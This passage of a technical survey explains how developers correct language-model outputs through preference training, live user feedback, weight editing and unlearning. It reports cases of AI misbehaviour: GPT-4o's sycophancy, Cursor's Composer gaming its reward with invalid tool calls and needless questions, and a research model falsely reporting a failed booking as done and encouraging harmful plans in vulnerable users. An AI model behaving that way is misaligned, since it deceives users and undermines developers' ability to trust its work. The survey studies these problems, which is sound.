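Developers can choose prompts that make useful samples more likely. Nie and colleagues prefer prompts where the model's answers get low or widely varying scores. If all the sampled answers to a prompt get about the same score, training does little to favour one over another. Nie and colleagues also found that prompts from the newest model's conversations worked better than older ones, raising one measure of engagement by 10.6%. Developers therefore have a reason to discard old conversations, including those with complaints about problems that no one has yet fixed.

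### When pushing down one answer raises a worse one

A developer who has a copy of the unacceptable output doesn't need to wait for the model to write it again. Direct preference optimisation, the method that Arif and colleagues used for their safety patches, trains on a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b* without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the score gives

*r*(*y*) = *β* ln[*π*(*y*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)] + *β* ln *Z*.

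The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Training can then minimise

−ln sigmoid(*β* ln[*π*(*a*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*a*)] − *β* ln[*π*(*b*)/*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*b*)]).

This quantity depends only on how much the ratio of *a*'s probability to *b*'s has changed, so it can improve while both become less likely. Suppose that *a*, the preferred answer, falls from 20% to 10% and *b*, the rejected one, falls from 10% to 1%. The quantity improves because *a* was twice as likely as *b* and is now ten times as likely. But the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 70% to 89%, and the formula doesn't ensure that those answers are acceptable.

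Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They first demonstrated it with small models giving one-word responses to statements. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" rose sharply. Training moves the model's prediction along the difference between the lists of numbers that represent the two words. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it, and what remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

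The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to make models safer. They had two models write pairs of answers to harmful requests, then trained them to prefer refusals. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and an automatic scorer chose between them. After training, Gemma 2B refused 54.8% of the requests, down from 80.5%, and Llama 3 8B refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%.

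The most effective remedy in these tests was to remove pairs of answers that were too similar. To find them, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal representations over all the tokens of each answer, giving *H*<sub>a</sub> for the preferred answer and *H*<sub>b</sub> for the rejected one, and calculate

*H*<sub>a</sub> · *H*<sub>b</sub> − |*H*<sub>a</sub>|².

A pair with a higher value is more likely to cause displacement. For filtering, the value is adjusted for the answers' lengths. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest values raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Counting the words that differed between two answers did not identify the harmful pairs.

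Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers with clearer contrasts also avoided the problem.

Likelihood displacement is often harmless, because the probability may move to another good answer. Nie and colleagues report that a small round of direct preference optimisation worked well for urgent safety and style fixes in their products. But the choice of pairs matters a lot. To correct the answer about Holmen, a developer should pair the murder story with a plain statement that the model has no information about him. Pairing it with a milder false story could make both stories less likely and a third false story more likely.

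## Training on feedback from live users

OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Cursor have all reported training released models on their users' reactions. In each case the reactions improved, but the model also picked up a behaviour the company didn't want.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

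The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, saved memories and recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and their relative weights matter a lot. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward based on user ratings scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the candid answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2 points.

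In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

The usual tests before release gave little warning. The model did well on prepared questions and in an *A/B test*, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, which no test in the release process measured. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

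The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. It relied on ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and a model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well on such measures.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

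A rollback works well when an update introduces a fault, because the developer has an earlier checkpoint without it. It would not have helped Holmen if the earlier checkpoints were just as likely to invent a crime. A rollback also removes everything else in the update, including any improvements.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's personality or honesty could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

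### Where the flattery came from

Ratings may have strengthened a tendency that the model already had. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models whose developers had published a checkpoint from each stage of training. Their tests covered giving up right answers under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and taking the user's side in personal matters. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and examples of good answers, their scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The biggest late rise came after preference training, when one model, OLMo 3, went from agreeing with 81.8% of users' opinions to 93.5% during a final stage that rewards checkable answers.

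These models learned from prepared comparisons rather than from ratings by people they had just flattered, so the study doesn't rule out thumbs-up data as a cause of flattery. But it does suggest that some flattery will remain after a developer removes a bad reward.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions, which made its chatbot say goodbye too often, is easier to interpret because the versions differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. In the version trained hardest on hearts, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model predicted hearts accurately, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. However,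 a heart doesn't show whether the answer helped.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a way to retrain Composer, the coding agent in Cursor's programming tool, several times a day. The tool records how users respond to the agent's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns the responses into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. One cycle takes about five hours.

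At this speed, nearly all the training data comes from the current version of the model. Older data would describe the mistakes of an earlier version, and training on it is more likely to push a behaviour too far.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. The agent also responded about 10% faster.

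Composer also learned two ways to get better rewards without doing better work. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file, because Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it. On a task where the agent succeeds 30% of the time, trying earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. An invalid call has no effect on training, so it is worth 0, which is better than −0.4. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor counted them as failures.

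Composer also started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward encouraged questions even when the request was clear. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that Composer was making fewer edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in a live product, because real users want their work done and will object. The argument is convincing for programming, where people notice when an agent stops editing, but less so for conversation, since GPT-4o's users initially liked the version that flattered them.

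### Why speed doesn't help one complaint

A programmer who complains to Composer in the morning may be using a new checkpoint by the afternoon, but there is no particular reason to expect the new checkpoint to handle the same request better. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches.

Suppose one interaction in ten ends with a dissatisfied message, and an update lowers that rate by a relative 3.13%, to about 9.7%. Cursor would need roughly 70,000 interactions with each version to distinguish the two rates with the usual 95% confidence. Meta had at least a million prompts for each version in its test of hearts, and the 95% range for its smaller gain, 9.7%, still ran from under 1% to about 19%.

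In a batch that size, other users' approval of similar edits easily outweighs one complaint. The tests before release won't catch the fault either, because they measure broad declines in quality and don't include the case the user reported. Frequent retraining on feedback can correct a common fault within days, but a user with a rare one still needs a developer to look at it.

### Learning from what the user said

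A thumbs-down or a rejected edit also doesn't show what was wrong. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents while people use them, distinguishes the judgement of the last action in a user's reply from any directions for doing it differently. A numerical reward captures only the judgement.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the direction as well. Their method relies on the fact that a model often gives a better answer after reading the user's objection. The model that has read the objection can therefore act as a teacher for the same model without it. Let *x* be the conversation up to the answer, *y* the answer and *o* the user's next message. Training minimises

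Σ<sub>*i*</sub> KL( *π*(· | *x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>) ‖ *π*(· | *x*, *o*, *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>) ).

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and *y*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub> is the tokens before token *i*. The first *π* gives the model's ordinary probabilities for the next token, and the second gives its probabilities when its context also includes the follow-up. The second set stays fixed during each update, so the first moves towards it.

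In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for YES or NO only. With that objection in its context, the model still assigns "YES" a high probability but assigns the remaining words a much lower one than before. Training therefore discourages the extra words and has little effect on the correct one. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities with and without it in context are nearly the same, so training barely changes the model.

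Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations preselected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 conversations picked at random.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
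| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on general answers and lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding. The improvement did not come from imitating the answers in the conversations, which older OpenAI models had written. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them, its score on general answers fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

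The method adapts much faster when all the messages come from one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after only 50 interactions. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. A developer could use the method to train a small set of extra weights for each user. A single complaint would then strongly affect the answers given to the person who made it, without changing anyone else's.

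It's hard to tell what such a model has learned about its user. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) have the model write down its guesses about the user's preferences, rate its confidence in each and revise them as new evidence arrives. In a similar test with simulated users, this raised one small model's win rate against the untrained version from 84.5% to 88.9%.

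### Deciding who should get the correction

If a shared model learns from users' follow-up messages, one person's preference could become the default for everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent this by splitting each message into parts and classifying each part in light of the original request. A part is a "Fix" if every fully correct answer would have to satisfy it, and the model learns it as a general rule. A part is a "Spec" if only some correct answers would satisfy it, and a second set of weights learns when that refinement is appropriate. A part that gives no usable direction is "Null".

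Suppose a user says that a date is wrong, then asks for a kitchen analogy, and then asks for a poem about something else. The correction is a Fix, the request for an analogy is a Spec, and the request for a poem is Null. Although this user wanted a kitchen analogy, it would be a mistake to train the model to use them with everyone.

This sorting doesn't show whether the user is right about the date. If the model wrongly accepts an objection and the developer trains on the exchange, the model may repeat the user's mistake to other people. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards bad behaviour, so a developer would need to check follow-ups before training on them.

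### Cursor's text hints

Developers can also write the correction themselves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes a method for correcting faults that occupy only a small part of a long task. Cursor inserts a short hint into the context at the point where the agent went wrong. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only.

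In Cursor's example, an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on. The hint is a reminder that lists the available tools. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Next call | Student, no hint | Teacher, with hint | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "find_file" (doesn't exist) | 60% | 2% | 20% |
| "search_files" (exists) | 30% | 88% | 70% |
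| Any other call | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Measured in the same way as in Kleine Buening's formula, the student's distance from the teacher starts at

0.6 ln(0.6/0.02) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.88) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 1.72,

and falls to about 0.30 after the training. The agent still makes the bad call one time in five, so it needs more examples, but each one pushes in the right direction.

An ordinary reward for the whole task would do much less to correct a failed call. If the agent made 300 calls and finished the job, one failed call would hardly affect its score. Training might even make that call slightly more likely, because it was part of a successful attempt.

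Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, provide evidence that feedback helps more when it is tied to specific parts of an output. They trained a model to solve problems using three kinds of feedback. Training with comments on each step of the model's reasoning scored 16.11 points higher than training with a simple right-or-wrong reward, and 5.27 points higher than showing the teacher a full reference solution. The step-by-step comments changed the model mainly at the tokens where its reasoning had failed.

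Hints come closest, of the training methods in this section, to correcting one reported output. To correct the answer about Holmen, a developer could insert a reminder to admit ignorance just before the words "gained attention due to a tragic event". The training would discourage the invented story at the point where it began. The developer would still have to check that the model hadn't also started to claim ignorance about people it can describe accurately.

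### How noisy the messages are

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the main argument against relying on follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise was rare, and some users praised a model for answering when it should have refused. This is partly why the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average.

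Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints were useful for training. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than those in most of the conversations, wrote new answers to 20,000 questions. One version used random questions, and another used questions whose original answers had drawn complaints. In a third version, GPT-4o mini also saw the complaint and tried to address it. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. The scores below are for questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Higher scores are better.

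| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| To random questions | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| To questions that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| To the same questions, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, it gave clearly worse results than using the other new answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state explicitly what the user wants. A model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

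In a later paper written partly in response to Liu and colleagues, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that complaints help models fix errors and that automatic judges often miss the fixes. Liu and colleagues had used GPT-4 to score both benchmarks, so their results may understate what the complaints contributed. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of individual answers and didn't train a model on them.

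Kleine Buening's results are better evidence about training than Liu's. They also come from WildChat conversations, and the improvement in following instructions doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, because a program can check the instructions in that test. The method also avoids one source of error in Liu's design, because no model has to write a new answer. Still, nobody has repeated Liu's experiment with a better judge, and the small gains from random conversations suggest that a model learns very little from most messages.

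Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of the raw data in *WildReward*. In their sample of 10,000 follow-ups, about 82% contained no clear verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Liu and colleagues found a much higher share of feedback, probably because they also counted rephrased questions and requests for clarification. Heavy filtering left *WildReward* with 186,000 usable examples, and a reward model trained on these did about as well as ones trained on paid annotators' comparisons.

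Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. While filtering their data, Peng, Qi and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without that correction, the reward model's accuracy on questions where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

Random mistakes in feedback tend to cancel out in a large batch, unlike systematic ones such as complaints about refusals and thumbs-up for flattery. Collecting more of these makes the problem worse. Drawing on a wider range of people generally helps. Peng, Qi and colleagues got better reward models when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users. *LLM Hypnosis* found that concentrated ratings from very few people can change a model for everyone, which is a reason to limit how much each person's ratings count.

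### Feedback from people who can't see the result

Sincere, careful users can also give feedback that misleads training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models work for simulated users by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a separate model classified as successful based on the users' reactions.

In an online shop, where users could see what the model had bought, one version of this reader counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed. A better version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models that relied on it stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks, then slowly got worse because they had too few good examples to learn from.

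In a customer service test, users could see the conversation but not whether the model had changed the right records. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the training examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Across 97 of the shopping runs, the share of failures among the training examples strongly predicted how badly the final model performed.

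A stranger who asked about Holmen might likewise have thanked ChatGPT for a clear answer, and even reading the reply carefully would not have revealed the error.

### When approval rewards manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published by Williams, Carroll and colleagues in 2024, before the GPT-4o update, tested what a model might learn if its main goal were users' approval. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users gave the model bad ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked for support with harmful plans, such as returning to drugs, and rated the model well if it encouraged them.

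Most real people would not reward that kind of encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training hardly changed its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies tested were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even when it made up three quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task it led the trained model to switch from falsely claiming success to talking users out of travelling.

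These results show what can happen under strong pressure for approval, but not how often it happens in practice. Language models simulated the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the reactions were unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

Evidence from real products now supports the milder part of their warning. The GPT-4o update showed that approval from real users can favour a worse model and that average results can hide the problem. Composer's unnecessary questions resemble the booking model's excuses, since both models avoided a step that might have drawn a bad reaction. OpenAI also noticed that saved memories sometimes made flattery worse, and memories can contain the kind of personal details that the simulated model used to choose its targets.

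Probably far more than 2% of people prefer models that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports that people placed more trust in the more sycophantic models.

Neither OpenAI nor Cursor has reported that a model singled out susceptible users. This is weak reassurance, because an average over all users would barely change if 2% of them got harmful advice. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers also read suspicious outputs from the conversations used in training, where such advice would be easier to find.

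## Editing the model's weights or internal activity

A developer can try to correct one false statement by changing only the part of the model that produces it. Such an *edit* is a small change to the model's weights or internal activity, made without full retraining. Unlike a filter or a system prompt, an edit to the weights applies in every product that uses the edited checkpoint. Current methods can change a fact in a few seconds, but many edits fail when a user words the question differently, and thousands of edits can ruin a model.

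### Rewriting one fact

Much of this research builds on ROME, a method from 2022. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) explains the idea behind it. A language model passes the numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, one part combines information from different tokens, and another part, the *MLP*, processes each token by itself. ROME treats some of the middle MLPs as lookup tables that take in a list of numbers representing a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower (the *key*), and output a list representing an associated fact, such as its location in Paris (the *value*).

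An edit then takes four steps:

1. Find the layer. Researchers disrupt the model's internal activity, restore it in one place at a time, and see where this brings back the original answer.
2. Run the model on text about the subject and record the key *k* that enters the chosen weight matrix *W*.
3. Adjust the output at that point until the model gives the new answer. The result is the new value *v*.
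4. Change *W* so that *k* produces *v*.

In its simplest form, leaving out a term that allows for how common different keys are, the last step is

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*<sup>T</sup> / (*k*<sup>T</sup>*k*).

This is a *rank-one* change, because it multiplies one column of numbers by one row. For any input *x*, the output changes by

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *x*) / (*k* · *k*),

so an input gets more of the correction the more it overlaps with the edited key.

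In a two-dimensional example of this effect, *W* is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and the edit should make the key (1, 0) produce the value (0, 1).

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap with the key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), some overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The formula applies 60% of the correction to the third input, whether that input comes from a rewording of the same question or represents someone with a similar name. This helps generality in the first case but harms locality in the second.

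*AlphaEdit* (2024) reduces the damage by restricting the change to directions that don't affect a sample of keys for facts worth preserving. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is such a key. The method first removes the part of *k* that overlaps with it, leaving (0.64, −0.48). It then uses this vector in place of *k*<sup>T</sup> in the formula, scaled so that the edit still has its full effect. The new matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) as required and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But it now sends (0, 1), which the simpler edit left unchanged, to (0.75, 0.25). Protecting both keys would leave no room for any edit. Real models have much more room because they have thousands of dimensions, but the method still protects only the sampled keys.

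Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, using CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. Afterwards the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 99% of cases and in 93% of rewordings. Its score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89% to 69%. The method worked about as well on Qwen2.5 but failed on Gemma 2 and Phi-3. In Gemma 2, an extra step that rescales the MLP's output may distort the edits.

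### Storing exceptions beside the model

Another approach leaves the original weights alone and keeps a list of exceptions, like the notebook of corrections that Mitchell described. In GRACE, each entry has a key, which records the model's internal activity on the input that caused the error, and a value that leads to the right answer. The software compares the model's current activity with the stored keys and, if one is close enough, substitutes the stored value. Otherwise the model runs as before.

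This design rarely changes unrelated answers, but a reworded question often produces activity too far from the stored key for the edit to apply. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects. On CounterFact, GRACE made Qwen3-8B give the new answer to 99.9% of the edited questions and left almost 100% of unrelated answers unchanged. The edited model gave the new answer to 2.3% of reworded questions, the same rate as the unedited model. ROME and AlphaEdit reached about 45% on reworded questions and nearly matched GRACE on the other two measures.

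None of the three helped with questions that depend indirectly on the edited fact. In Mitchell's example, a model learns who the new British prime minister is and then has to name the prime minister's wife. On a set of such questions, Qwen3-8B scored 25.0% before editing, 23.5% with AlphaEdit and 25.9% with GRACE. Chen and colleagues' own editor, a second network that learns from many example edits how to adjust the weights, scored 48%, and 89% when its training included some questions of this type. An editor can apparently learn to extend a correction to facts that depend on it, but it needs suitable training examples.

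*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores edits in altered copies of one of the model's weight matrices. For each input, the software measures how differently the copy and the original would respond, and uses the copy only if the difference is large. Training makes the difference large for edited questions and small for unrelated ones. The system also tests its edits. When too many fail, it deletes the copy with the highest error rate and trains a new one on the failed cases.

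### Why the test scores are too high

Most of the scores above come from tests that are easier than answering a real user. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on ordinary trivia questions that Llama 2 had got wrong. Success was about 96% on the usual tests, but averaged 38.5% when the model had to write its own answer and decide where to stop.

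One cause is *teacher forcing*, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) defines as giving the model the question together with the correct answer and predicting all the answer's tokens in one pass. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model would begin with "Albert". A user would get a wrong name. In the test, however, the model is given "Wilhelm" before it predicts the second word and "Wilhelm Conrad" before it predicts the third, so it may get both right and score two out of three.

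Older tests also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. Yang and colleagues found that ROME's edits to Llama 3 8B were right 95% of the time with this cut-off and 48% without it. Some models kept repeating the correct name, and others gave the right answer and then added something false. Putting an instruction before the question lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. In the full realistic test, GRACE succeeded on 1% to 2% of the trivia questions.

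For someone like Holmen, the realistic test is the one that matters. A model that correctly said it had no information about him and then described a murder would pass a test that stopped after the first sentence.

### Many edits in sequence

A developer with many users would need to keep making new edits, and each one can disturb earlier ones. *REPAIR* reports how well three methods work on Llama 3 8B as the number of edits rises from 1 to 1,000.

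| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85% → 1% | 80% → 1% | 99% → 1% |
| GRACE | 97% → 93% | 36% → 8% | 100% → 100% |
| REPAIR | 94% → 68% | 92% → 65% | 100% → 89% |

REPAIR has the best balance after 1,000 edits, although nearly a third of its corrections no longer work. Its real performance is probably lower. On the same model and the same collection of questions, GRACE scored under 4% after a single edit in Yang and colleagues' realistic test, compared with 97% here.

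Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another and found that almost every method became unusable. Models edited with ROME answered 0.1% of the questions correctly. Simple fine-tuning of one layer did best, at 40.5% on average, but it badly disrupted unrelated answers. The other methods averaged about 3%, though Yang and colleagues report 9.3% because they mistakenly included fine-tuning. When they made 100 edits in five batches with MEMIT, a version of ROME for many facts, each new batch damaged the earlier ones and was less effective itself.

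AlphaEdit lasts longer but not indefinitely. Suresh and Hariharan found that it was stable up to about 3,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models they tested preferred the new answer to the old one only 48% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, but the researchers could not tell whether this recovery was real. Llama 3 8B's general knowledge score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous, which suggests that a long series of factual corrections can weaken a model's safety training.

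### Edits to models that write code

Programming is a good test for edits because outdated code is easy to identify. Models keep calling functions that a library has replaced, such as `torch.svd()`, which was replaced by `torch.linalg.svd()`. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests ten editing methods on more than 70 such functions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder named the right function after editing. The last column shows how often it made the same call as before in unrelated code.

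| Method | Original code | Same code, rewritten | Other code that needs the function | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 85.2% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| Replacing the call in the output | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

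AlphaEdit and ROME rely on identifying a subject with a fact attached to it, but a few lines of code before a function call contain no obvious subject. AdaLoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning, trains small added matrices throughout the model. It generalises well but changes about half of the unrelated calls. Lin and colleagues' improved version, AdaLoRA-L, identifies the layers that matter for all functions and leaves those unchanged, editing only layers that matter for the function being corrected. An edit takes about four seconds on one graphics card.

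The last row is a filter that searches the model's output for the old name, substitutes the new one and lets the model continue from there. By this measure it does better than any edit on new code and does almost no damage elsewhere. But a new function often needs different arguments. On the original code, AdaLoRA-L got the whole line right 64% of the time, compared with 23% for the filter. On other code the two were about equal, at 21% and 23%. The filter also delays every output.

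In *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code*, Yang and Lo (2024) call this kind of repair a *hotfix*, a software maintenance term for a small, quick change that addresses one urgent problem until a proper fix is ready. They trained small sets of extra weights to make CodeGen, an older family of code models, write the repaired versions of known bugs. The best hotfix roughly doubled how often the models wrote the repaired code and halved how often they wrote the bug. Another reduced leaks of email addresses by up to 99.3%. Training it took five minutes on one graphics card for the smaller model, and the file for the larger model was 13.9 megabytes.

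### Unlearning and tracing the training data

A developer may want the model to forget a wrong answer when there is no right answer to replace it. Methods for this are called *unlearning*. The most direct one, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable.

Reversed training has no natural stopping point, because the model can always make a text still less likely. When Yang and Lo did only this with buggy code, their models stopped writing both the bugs and the repairs. They got better results by including the ratio

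*G* / (*G* + *U*)

in the quantity that training minimises. *G* is the model's loss on the repaired code and *U* its loss on the bug, where a higher loss means that the model finds the text less likely. If *G* stays at 1, raising *U* from 1 to 3 lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.25, but raising it from 3 to 9 lowers it only to 0.1. Training therefore gains less and less from pushing the bug further away.

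LANCET looks for the training examples behind the unwanted output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*, estimate how the probability of that output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. To a good approximation, the effect is

−*g*<sub>out</sub> · (*G* + *λI*)<sup>−1</sup>*g*<sub>ex</sub>.

Here *g*<sub>out</sub> is the direction of weight change that makes the output more likely, and *g*<sub>ex</sub> is the direction that increases the loss on the training example. The matrix *G*, unrelated to the *G* above, describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the weights, and *λ* keeps the calculation stable. A positive score means the example made the output more likely. LANCET then trains the model away from the examples with the largest positive scores and towards those with the largest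 negative scores, and penalises changes on the rest.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues added 1,400 harmful examples to about 11,600 safe ones and trained two models on the mixture. They then scored the models' answers to new prompts for harmfulness and helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mixture | 0.39 | 0.71 |
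| After gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| After LANCET | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Retrained without the harmful examples | 0.17 | 0.70 |

LANCET matched full retraining here, but the researchers had planted the harmful examples, so they knew there was something to find. In Holmen's case, noyb found no article that linked him to a murder. Tracing the answer to its training data might lead to thousands of accurate crime reports, each with a tiny influence, and training the model away from those reports would make it worse at describing real crimes.

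### Steering internal activity

*Activation steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal activity while it writes, without changing the weights. Researchers usually find the vector by taking the average difference in activity between two kinds of answer, such as formal and casual ones.

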